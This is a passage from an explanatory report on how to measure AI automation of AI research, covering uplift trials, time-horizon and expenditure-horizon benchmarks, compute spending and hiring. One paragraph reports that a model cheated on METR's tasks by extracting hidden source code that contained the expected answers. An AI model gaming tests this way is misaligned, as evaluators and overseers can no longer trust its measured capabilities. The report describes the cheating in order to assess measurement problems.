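| Original 16 | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original 16 | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The results suggest that AI had started to save time, but both of the later intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helps most. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably added to the refusals.

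Of the developers who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has two tasks like that, plus eight that take 2 hours either way. All ten would take 20 hours with AI and 56 without, a saving of 64%. If the developer submitted only the other eight, the trial would show no saving.

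But 64% may overestimate what AI adds. If the developer would never have spent 20 hours on either of the two large tasks, then AI made two more pieces of work possible rather than saving 36 hours, and the value of that work might be large or small. A survey about speed tends to count all of this as time saved, while METR's trial left much of it out. That could explain part of the gap between their results.

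Agents caused other difficulties. Developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some developers wrote better or more thoroughly tested code in one condition than in the other, so the times weren't for equivalent work. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

A later reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to estimate how much the missing people and tasks mattered. METR had estimated an overall speedup of about 6%. With values deliberately chosen to favour AI, the reanalysis put it at about 20%. This suggests that selection could hide a good part of the gain, but even 20% is far below the twofold or fourfold gains reported in the surveys of early 2026. Better models may account for some of the remaining difference, since the trial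 mostly used tools from late 2025.

METR has considered several other designs. More people might follow the rules if trials were shorter, more intensive and better paid. Giving everyone the same tasks would prevent developers from withholding tasks, but the work would be less like their real work. METR could also allow some developers to use AI for everything and forbid it to others, although even more people might then refuse to take part. In July 2026 METR still considered it very difficult to measure uplift accurately by experiment.

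The problem will probably get worse as AI improves, because the group without AI will take longer to do the same tasks and METR will have to pay for that time. An AI company could avoid some of this by giving its newest model to a random half of its researchers and the previous one to the rest. Fewer people would object, but the trial would measure the gain from one model to the next rather than the gain over having no AI.

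### Recording how researchers spend their time

Recording what researchers do also avoids relying on memory. Chan and colleagues propose software that uses AI to classify the activity on a researcher's screen. It would separate ordinary research work, such as writing code, designing experiments and reading papers, from work with AI, such as instructing an agent or checking its output. The company would report the mean and median share of time its researchers spend on each activity.

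In METR's first trial, people watched screen recordings of the developers and labelled what they were doing, to within about ten seconds. In the 74 usable recordings, which covered 84 hours, developers with access to AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent more of it instructing the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output, and they were idle slightly more often. These changes did not make them faster in this trial.

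Chan and colleagues would regard a large shift from doing research to working with AI as strong evidence of automation. Time spent reviewing would also show how much oversight people were carrying out, but total hours could be misleading without a count of what there was to review. Suppose a researcher reviews 20 pieces of agents' work in 4 hours a week, then six months later reviews 120 pieces in 12 hours a week. Total review time has tripled, but the average time per piece has fallen from 12 minutes to 6.

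Time records are also a poor guide to who makes the decisions, since an important decision can take only a few minutes. They omit any thinking done away from the computer.

Privacy may be the greatest obstacle. Software that can distinguish reviewing code from reading a paper can also capture private messages, and employees may worry that managers will use the data to judge them. Chan and colleagues expect privacy concerns and warn that detailed breakdowns could reveal a company's research priorities to competitors. The software could classify activity on each employee's own computer and send the company only weekly totals for whole teams. This would protect individuals better, but nobody could check the classifications without the recordings.

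## Benchmarks of AI systems on research tasks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Anyone with access to a model can run one, without asking researchers to fill in questionnaires or record their screens. The score measures what an AI system can do under test conditions. Companies usually start relying on an ability some time after it first appears in tests, so Chan and colleagues treat benchmarks as a leading indicator of automation.

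A benchmark score measures the share of test tasks that an agent completes, not the share of AI research and development that it does. An agent that completes 80 of the 100 tasks chosen for a test might do half of its developer's research or none of it. Rising scores can show that automated research is getting closer, but they can't show how far away it is.

### Research benchmarks and their successors

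OpenAI and METR built three of the best-known benchmarks of AI research in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model of a dataset. At first, the best agent earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of them. METR's RE-Bench compares agents with human experts on seven open-ended engineering problems. The best agents initially scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high when both had 32 hours in total. In OpenAI's PaperBench, agents try to reproduce 20 machine learning papers from scratch, and the best agent at first scored 21%.

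METR later included RE-Bench in the larger set of tasks it uses to measure models' time horizons, according to its notes on version 1.1 of that set (METR, 2026). It had expanded the set to keep up with better models, but by February the best models could already do almost all of the new version, according to a METR progress report (METR, 2026).

Evaluators have since moved to harder tests. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR couldn't establish an upper limit on its abilities. In September, METR (2026) used five tasks to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5, including a race to train a small language model on a limited budget and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, mainly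 because of Mythos 5.2's result in the training race, but thought it probably couldn't automate AI research completely.

### The time horizon

METR's time horizon puts short and long tasks on a single scale. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is expected to succeed at a given rate. The most widely quoted rate is 50%. The time horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the agent runs, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

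To find out how long the tasks take, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt them. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people finish a task in 4 and 9 hours and a third gives up, it counts as a 6-hour task. METR next runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β).

Here *t* is the time a task takes a human, *h* is the 50% horizon (the value of *t* at which the success rate is 50%), and β describes how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

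Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists METR's figures as of October 2026, gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview the longest horizons, about 17.4 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%. Those two values imply β is about 0.8. The same curve predicts 91% success on one-hour tasks, and 99% only on tasks that take a person less than about three and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more short tasks and a few faulty ones would distort the result. But the calculation illustrates why a horizon of two working days doesn't mean someone can safely leave an agent alone for two days' worth of work.

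The 50% rate describes tasks of that length as a group, and the success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

According to METR's fit, the horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, or grown roughly sevenfold per year. But only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The confidence interval for Mythos Preview's horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. Understanding AI reported a similarly wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 and quoted METR's David Rein, who called the measurement "extremely noisy."

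Cheating has made the results even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test environment, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a wide confidence interval (13 to 11,400 hours) because several of the longest tasks then had no data. METR considered none of these figures robust, so it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model wasn't far beyond its competitors. This was reasonable for one model, but evaluators can't detect a break in the trend by assuming that it has continued.

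The tasks and their human completion times are also open to dispute. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that about a third of the tasks in HCAST, one of the collections METR draws on, have solutions that can appear in models' training data. It is even more critical of how METR collected the completion times. METR thinks the times are probably too long, because its contractors lack the background knowledge of someone who does similar work every day. But leaving out unsuccessful attempts biases the times downward, since the people who gave up might have needed much longer.

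METR released an update in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

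### The expenditure horizon

The time horizon doesn't fully account for cost. An agent might solve a problem only after running thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, and a pass-or-fail score doesn't measure partial progress. In July 2026 METR proposed the expenditure horizon for problems where the aim is to improve a number, such as a model's training time. It is the budget at which people begin to make more progress than an AI agent would with the same money.

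The invented figures below show how the two cost curves cross. People improve the program by 1% for every $2,500, while the agent improves it quickly at first and then more slowly.

| Total budget | Improvement by the agent | Improvement by people |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| $1,000 | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| $2,000 | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| $3,000 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| $6,000 | 1.3% | 2.4% |

The expenditure horizon is $3,000, but a company should stop paying for the agent before then. Raising the agent's budget from $1,000 to $2,000 gains only another 0.2%, which people could achieve for $500. Stopping at $1,000 saves the company $1,250, because the same improvement would have cost $2,250 in labour. METR thinks this saving reflects the agent's economic value somewhat better than the expenditure horizon does, but the horizon is easier to estimate.

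Running an agent twice would not necessarily double the gain, even if the agent beats people on a $1,000 budget. METR compares the problem to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches quickly picks the apples there, and a second agent of the same kind finds few left. People are slower but can reach higher. An agent will therefore seem worse on a problem that other agents have already worked on.

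### Six agents and the NanoGPT speedrun

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Entries have a clear score and take little compute to check. The contest has also produced methods that people use elsewhere, such as Muon, a technique for adjusting a model's weights during training.

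To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. These records took 142 hours in total and made training 9.8% faster, which is about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record. After correcting for the model's tendency to guess too low, METR estimated about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, this is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

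The estimate is rough. For one record, the contributor reported 40 hours of reading and experiments, while the model estimated about 7 from the short piece of code that resulted. The contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and little of that work is visible in the code. One contributor also reported about 500 hours of background thinking and conversation over a year in which he set 18 records. That adds about 28 hours per record, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported for the six records. Including it would roughly double the human time per record and make the agents' results better by comparison.

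METR then started six agents, each using a different model, from record 78, which had a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could use 32 chips and spend up to $10,000 over five days. METR chose a recent record because agents that started from a 2024 version seemed to remember later improvements. One of those agents wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements".

The agents built on two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but their gains were noise and disappeared when METR tested the final programs again. Training times vary slightly from run to run, so trying many variants and keeping the fastest tends to select a lucky one. If measured times typically vary by 0.3%, the best of 100 changes that do nothing will look about 0.75% faster on average. METR guarded against this by rerunning every claimed improvement at least 40 times.

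The other four agents had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. METR summarises the range for all six as $0 to $3,000. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, making training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. METR compares this to one or two human contributions.

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the two best agents' changes and judged about 70% of the ideas mergeable, but those ideas accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. One rejected change switched off part of the training once the model was very close to the target. The maintainer thought the underlying technique was reasonable, but that the agent had fitted it too closely to this particular target. One of GPT-5.5's best ideas was a faster way of loading data, which it found by studying its own training logs. The maintainer described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with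 knobs", of limited use for other models.

The mergeable part comes to about 0.9% for Opus 4.8 and 0.5% for GPT-5.5, which would have cost roughly $2,250 and $1,250 in human labour. METR spent up to $10,000 on each run. Most of that went on experiments, and METR says its setup encouraged too many, so runs with a better setup might cost much less. But METR doubts that cheaper experiments would raise the maximum speedup.

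The expenditure horizon also depends heavily on the assumed cost of human progress, as METR's alternative calculations show.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

At the lowest cost, GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead. The improvement at the crossing point varies less, at least between the two higher costs. For Opus 4.8, it is about 1.3% at $2,500 and 1.4% at $10,000, because its progress had nearly levelled off by then.

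The measure works only as long as the curves for agents and people cross. If a future agent could improve the program by 1% for every $1,000, however much it had already spent, people would never catch up and the agent would have no expenditure horizon. Reporting a very large number would be misleading, since people would not do better at any budget. METR suggests reporting the agent's cost per 1% improvement from then on, as it did for people. If agents stayed ahead at every budget on all the problems that matter in AI research, the research would count as automated by many definitions.

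The speedrun tests agents working alone, and METR expects a person with an agent to do better in some cases. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* objects more broadly to tests of autonomous research, arguing that a laboratory can speed up by using AI for parts of the research process long before AI can carry out a whole project. An agent with an expenditure horizon of zero could still save researchers a lot of time.

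### Efficiency and the slope of capability scores

Another approach is to look for the effects of faster research in the models themselves. Chan and colleagues propose measuring compute efficiency, or how much less compute is needed each year to reach a given benchmark score. If a score that took 100 units of compute last year takes 50 this year, efficiency has doubled.

Efficiency was already improving quickly before agents did much research. METR cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Only an increase in that rate would be evidence of automation. Even then, the cause might be larger training runs rather than new methods, because some existing methods improve efficiency more at larger scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which transformers, the design behind current language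 models, were 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one compute budget and 26 times as efficient at a budget 30 times larger.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* combines the two sources of progress, more compute and better methods, in a quantity called effective compute. Effective compute is the amount of compute that would have produced the same improvement without new methods. If a model uses twice the compute and methods that are twice as efficient, its effective compute is four times as high.

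The combined figure shows why a faster rise in capability isn't enough evidence that AI researchers caused it. In this invented example, scores rise by a fixed amount each time effective compute doubles.

| | Growth in compute per year | Growth in efficiency per year | Growth in effective compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 times | 3 times | 12 times |
| The company buys more chips | 12 times | 3 times | 36 times |
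| Research goes twice as fast | 4 times | 9 times | 36 times |

In both of the later cases, scores rise about 1.4 times as fast as before, so only someone who knows how much compute the company used can tell the two cases apart.

Moving compute to a new use can also speed up progress temporarily. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, estimated that the time horizon was growing by a factor of about 10 a year, up from about 3 before 2024. It expected growth to slow once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable part of compute spending. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount much faster than its total compute for a while, but not once reinforcement learning uses most of the total.

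Epoch AI found that the acceleration in its combined index also appeared in two of three other capability measures, including the time horizon. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. All the measures rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers, where reasoning models do especially well, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch AI also found that several other accelerating curves fitted each measure well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

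Anthropic and OpenAI also track the capability of their own models. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, and according to Mowshowitz, the baseline was March 2024 to October 2025. Much of that period falls after reasoning models appeared, so their arrival alone can't easily explain the increase. METR also saw Anthropic's data on training compute and concluded only that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

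Outsiders have less evidence. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Even a company with full access detects an acceleration in research late. If agents begin to double the pace of research in January and the company trains its next model from April to July, the first score that reflects the change arrives in August. One high score might be luck, so the company needs scores from several models to establish that they are rising faster. By then, its researchers may have been working with more capable agents for most of a year.

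### What the benchmarks leave out

Benchmark designers prefer tasks with a clear goal and a quick, automatic check, but much of AI research has neither. Benchmarks usually tell the agent which problem to work on and what counts as success, though a few test how well it chooses between research ideas. In METR's follow-up work on the time horizon, agents did much worse when people judged their results as a whole than when automatic tests scored them.

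On an open-ended research task with an unclear goal in METR's June evaluation, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning may help explain these weaknesses, because it works best when a computer can check an answer quickly, and the value of a new research direction may not be clear for months.

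In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 generalists with outstanding forecasting records whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The specialists' median probability was 20% and the generalists' was 8%. Both groups thought that AI beating people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would give them little new information, partly because many already expected it. When they imagined AI beating people on open-ended, month-long projects, the generalists' median rose to 18%, while the specialists' barely changed.

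Benchmarks with longer projects would still not capture how expensive it can be to check results. An entry in the NanoGPT speedrun trains in under two minutes, so an agent can try hundreds of variants and test the promising ones repeatedly. The value of a change to the main training of a leading model may not be clear until the company has spent millions of dollars on compute. Researchers first try such changes on small models, and someone then has to decide whether the evidence justifies a larger run. Benchmarks that use only problems with cheap tests leave out that decision, and METR acknowledges that choosing such problems could make agents look more useful than they are.

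## Spending, computing power and hiring

A company that hands research over to AI systems should spend differently, because it needs computing power to run them and may need fewer new researchers. Its accounts, staff numbers and job advertisements therefore provide evidence of automation that outsiders can partly check. This evidence comes from real research rather than test tasks.

### Capital share

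Chan and colleagues propose tracking the capital share, which is compute costs as a percentage of all research and development spending:

capital share = 100 × research compute / (research compute + research staff + other research costs).

They rate this as highly feasible because companies already separate these costs for budgets and taxes. If AI takes over work that people used to do, compute's share of spending should rise and pay's share should fall.

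But the capital share can also rise when nobody's work has changed. Suppose a company spends $1,000 million a year on research, including $600 million on compute, so its capital share is 60%. If it spends another $600 million on larger training runs, compute rises to $1,200 million out of $1,600 million, and the share to 75%. The table compares this with other changes, in millions of dollars.

| | Training runs | Experiments | Running agents | Staff and other | Capital share | Agents' share of compute |
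|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 150 | 430 | 20 | 400 | 60% | 3% |
| Larger training runs | 750 | 430 | 20 | 400 | 75% | 2% |
| Agents replace some staff | 150 | 430 | 70 | 300 | 68% | 11% |
| Compute prices halve | 75 | 215 | 10 | 400 | 43% | 3% |
| Staff and other costs rise by half | 150 | 430 | 20 | 600 | 50% | 3% |

Only the third row involves automation, and it raises the capital share by less than the larger training runs do.

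Better AI can even lower the capital share. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. Let *a* be the fraction of research tasks that machines do, and *C* the amount of work a dollar buys from machines on those tasks, relative to people. If the tasks are poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of 0.5), the formula for the capital share simplifies to

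*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)√*C*).

When machines do half of the tasks and cost the same as people for the same work, the capital share is 50%. If machines become 100 times as cost-effective, the share falls to 9%, because the laboratory needs so little money for the automated half that it spends most of its budget on the tasks only people can do. If machines then take over 90% of the tasks, the share rises to 47%, which is still lower than when they did half of the tasks at the same cost as people.

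In this model, the capital share has one direct use, which is to calculate how much research speeds up when machines get better at the tasks they already do. A 1% improvement speeds up research by 1% times the capital share. If the capital share is 9%, a 10% improvement speeds up research by less than 1%.

### The compute that runs the agents

The agents' column in the table shows internal inference, the compute a company uses to run models for its own staff. This is a better indicator than total compute of how much R&D AI does, because a company buys it partly in place of researchers' hours. Total compute also includes training runs, which use the same number of chips whether a person or an agent designed them.

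Chan and colleagues propose that companies report how they divide compute among the stages of training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and serving customers. They suggest comparing spending on internal inference with spending on serving customers, to distinguish automation from ordinary business growth. If a company's spending on internal inference grows from $5 million to $15 million while its spending on serving customers grows from $100 million to $300 million, both have tripled and the ratio is still 5%. If internal inference grows to $60 million instead, the ratio rises to 20%, and business growth is a less likely explanation for the increase.

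Internal inference could remain a small share of compute even in a heavily automated company. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, allots only 5–10% of the leading company's compute to running the artificial researchers, compared with 35% for their experiments and 20% for generating synthetic training data. If agents launch ten times as many experiments, most of the extra compute they use is counted under experiments rather than inference.

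OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. If it had 1,000 researchers and each one's agents used $5,000 of compute a day (both figures are invented), the agents would use $1.25 billion of compute over 250 days, or 2.5% of the total. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the value of agent use by OpenAI's researchers was recently doubling about every month. Three more doublings would raise the 2.5% to 20% if total compute stayed the same. A company that published how much of its compute budget goes to its researchers' agents would reveal such a change long before it affected the capital share much.

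Companies have little reason to publish how they divide their compute, because competitors would learn a good deal about their strategy. In 2024, many developers stopped disclosing even the compute used for the main phase of training. Sorting the compute into categories also takes some work. Chan and colleagues suggest using one classifier to label the jobs that staff submit to a cluster and another to label the logs of agents and chats.

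### What outsiders can work out from the accounts

OpenAI's spending in 2024 is the best-studied case. Press reports collected by Epoch AI put it at $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI spread the research compute cost over several years, which presumably explains why Epoch AI's estimate of its research and development compute spending that year, about $5 billion, is higher than the reported $4 billion for training and research. For 2025, Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion.

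According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), only around $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Much of this went to finding out which model variants were worth keeping, but the accounts don't show whether a person or an AI system drew the conclusions.

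Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers that published their finances before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final training runs took about 23% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. To estimate the cost of a run, they divide its total number of calculations by what a chip performs in an hour, then multiply by the hourly rent:

cost = calculations / (peak speed per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

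Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. A run of 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, on chips with a peak of about 10¹⁵ per second, costs roughly $7 million at 25% utilisation and $2 per chip per hour. Denain and Wu consider 15–35% and $1.50–$3 plausible for the main phase of training, so the same run could cost from about $4 million to $17 million.

Calculating the capital share also requires the cost of research staff, which outsiders rarely know. But they can calculate a minimum for the share by treating every expense except compute for customers as a research cost. The table shows this calculation with figures from Epoch AI, in millions of dollars.

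| | Research compute | Compute for customers | All other costs | Minimum capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 59% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 142 | 38 | 134 | 51% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 183 | 9 | 120 | 60% |

The true shares must be higher, since some of the other costs are for sales and administration. This means compute was already more than half of research spending at all three companies in 2025, when agents did much less of the work than they do now. A high capital share is normal in this industry, so only a change in it could be evidence of automation.

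Anthropic's row is the least certain because it relies on press reports of the company's own projections, including a loss of $5.2 billion before items such as depreciation. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports an operating loss of more than $8 billion for 2025, based on the company's filing for its stock market listing. The two losses cover slightly different costs. If the $2.8 billion difference were all pay and other expenses, the minimum capital share would fall to 42%, and if it were all research compute, the minimum would rise to 70%.

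The filing also shows that Anthropic spent a total of $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, when revenue was $16.8 billion. Revenue grew by 45% from one quarter to the next, and compute spending grew by over 70% if the two compute figures count the same things. Higher spending on research could explain the faster growth in compute spending, but neither compute figure separates research from serving customers.

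Another possible explanation is that Anthropic has started paying for capacity before it needs it. Tully counts $630 billion of contracts for computing infrastructure and reports that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of them, even if it doesn't use the capacity. Idle chips would raise a company's spending on compute without contributing to its research.

Accounting rules also make companies hard to compare. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their models through cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic pays for the compute behind those sales, while OpenAI did not before 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. So even if the two companies had identical agents and customers, Anthropic would have reported more compute for customers, and its internal inference would have looked smaller by comparison.

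### Signs of substitution in hiring

If AI systems were replacing researchers, a company might stop hiring new graduates, leave posts empty when people resign, or put two people on a project that once had six. It might also keep the same number of staff while its compute multiplies, leaving fewer researchers per unit of compute.

Chan and colleagues recommend counting researchers by team and seniority. They exclude business staff and people who build products on top of existing models, because growth in sales staff could hide a fall in research staff. They would also track the spread of researchers' performance, using rough indicators such as salaries or compute budgets. A widening gap between the best researchers and the others could mean that AI tools greatly help the people who use them well. Headcount also matters for oversight, because a smaller research staff has fewer people to review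 what agents do.

Most public headcounts combine all these jobs. By rough outside estimates, total staff has been growing about 1.7-fold a year at OpenAI and threefold at Anthropic. Compute spending has been growing faster, threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. At those rates, the number of employees per dollar of compute falls by about 43% a year at OpenAI and 25% at Anthropic.

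Much of AI companies' compute serves customers, so total compute can grow faster than staff without replacing researchers. OpenAI's research compute was projected to grow about 1.8 times from 2024 to 2025, which is close to the growth in its staff. In that year at least, there is little sign that OpenAI was using fewer people per unit of research compute.

Job postings can distinguish research hiring from sales hiring. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) classified the open roles at leading AI companies in early March.

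| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |
| Sales and related roles, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related roles, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |

OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development made up 3% of its list, which implies about 700 openings in total and roughly 50 in research. Research was a small share of the openings, but OpenAI was still hiring researchers. The share can also shrink without any cut in research if a company advertises more sales jobs.

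Comparing companies is even harder. Google DeepMind advertises few sales jobs because Google's sales force sells its models, so research would make up a larger share of its openings than of OpenAI's even if both hired researchers at the same rate. xAI had 27 openings for people who produce or label training data, work that the other companies mostly outsource.

Postings are also a poor measure of how many people a company hires. Denain and Hutcheson note that one advertisement for a research engineer might lead to ten hires or none. Epoch AI now keeps a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings, which will let researchers see whether junior research roles become rarer or stay open longer. But when a posting disappears, outsiders can't tell whether the company filled the job or decided it no longer needed anyone.

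Evidence on junior researchers is thin. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* found that only 11 of 69 openings at AI safety organisations stated a minimum amount of experience, with a median of four years. Early-career roles made up a similarly small share of Anthropic's postings. There is no earlier snapshot to compare with, so this could be a recent change or the way these organisations have always hired.

Executives have talked more about automating research than about hiring fewer researchers. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said in 2025 that one was "a few years away". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic describes in its filing a business plan built around "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. OpenAI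 tells business customers that agents give its researchers more capacity to pursue promising ideas. Most Anthropic staff surveyed in April doubted that a model could already replace a junior colleague.

Research on the wider labour market doesn't settle the question either. Some studies find that employment has fallen among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, relative to their peers, while others find no broad effect. These studies cover all sorts of employers, few of which have as much money or as much demand for researchers as AI companies do.

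### Why headcount can rise until the end

Steady hiring is weak evidence against automation, because AI can make the remaining human work more valuable. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models how this can happen. Economists use "O-ring" to describe production in which one bad component can ruin the whole product, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, the qualities of the different tasks multiply, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that machines don't do.

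For example, suppose a research project consists of choosing an idea, writing the code and interpreting the results. A researcher has six hours, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. Machines do a task at quality 2.

| Tasks done by machines | Researcher's hours per remaining task | Value of the project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 |
| Code | 3 | 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 |
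| Code and interpretation | 6 | 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 |

Once two of the three tasks are automated, the researcher's six hours produce three times as much value as before. The project is still worth nothing without the researcher, because nobody would choose the idea, so the company has more reason to hire researchers than it did at the start. But if a machine learns to choose ideas at quality 6, the project is worth 24 with or without the researcher, and the company suddenly has no reason to hire one.

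In the same example, the company gains by handing over the coding even to a machine of quality 1, half as good as the researcher was. The researcher can then give more attention to the other two tasks, which makes the project worth 1 × 3 × 3 = 9 instead of 8. At quality 0.8 the project would be worth only 7.2, so the company would not use the machine at all. A small improvement in an AI model can therefore suddenly change how a company divides the work, as Gans and Goldfarb find in their more general economic model.

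They conclude that when tasks depend on one another, adding up the ones AI can do will overstate how many workers it displaces. In AI research, the last bottleneck is likely to be setting the direction or checking what agents produce.

But companies won't necessarily hire more researchers when their labour becomes more valuable. A company may pay its best researchers more instead, especially if it lacks the compute to test more people's ideas. It could also stop hiring junior researchers early on, if their work consists mostly of the tasks that AI takes over first. The ratio of senior to junior researchers would then be a better early sign of automation than the total number of researchers, although the ratio would also rise if a company decided it could afford more experienced people.

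### Rival causes

AI companies have changed in several other ways while automating, most obviously in their funding. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one round in May 2026, according to Tully. A company with that much money can buy compute faster than it can recruit and train good researchers, which would raise its capital share even if it had no AI agents.

Competition for talent pushes the share the other way. Fortune (2025) reported in June that AI companies were using very high pay and strict non-compete terms to keep researchers, while Anthropic was drawing engineers away from OpenAI and DeepMind. When a researcher moves between companies, one headcount falls and the other rises, though AI may not have caused either change.

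Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the cost of a given amount of computing is falling quickly, but use is growing faster, so total spending is still rising. Memory's share of the component costs of AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

A company's strategy directly affects its hiring. In March, OpenAI was recruiting for robotics and a portable device with a camera, while Anthropic was concentrating on its existing products. A company that moves from basic research to products may advertise fewer research jobs regardless of what its AI agents can do.

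| Change | Rival causes | Evidence that would favour automation |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share rises | New funding, dearer chips, idle capacity, a strategy of larger training runs | Internal inference grows faster than other research compute |
| Internal inference grows | More staff, dearer models, wasteful use | Agents complete more tasks that people used to do |
| Fewer researchers per unit of compute | New funding, cheaper chips, a shortage of talent | Projects of similar size need fewer people |
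| Fewer junior hires | Less funding, competition for experienced staff, a change of strategy | Teams that use agents most cut junior hiring most |

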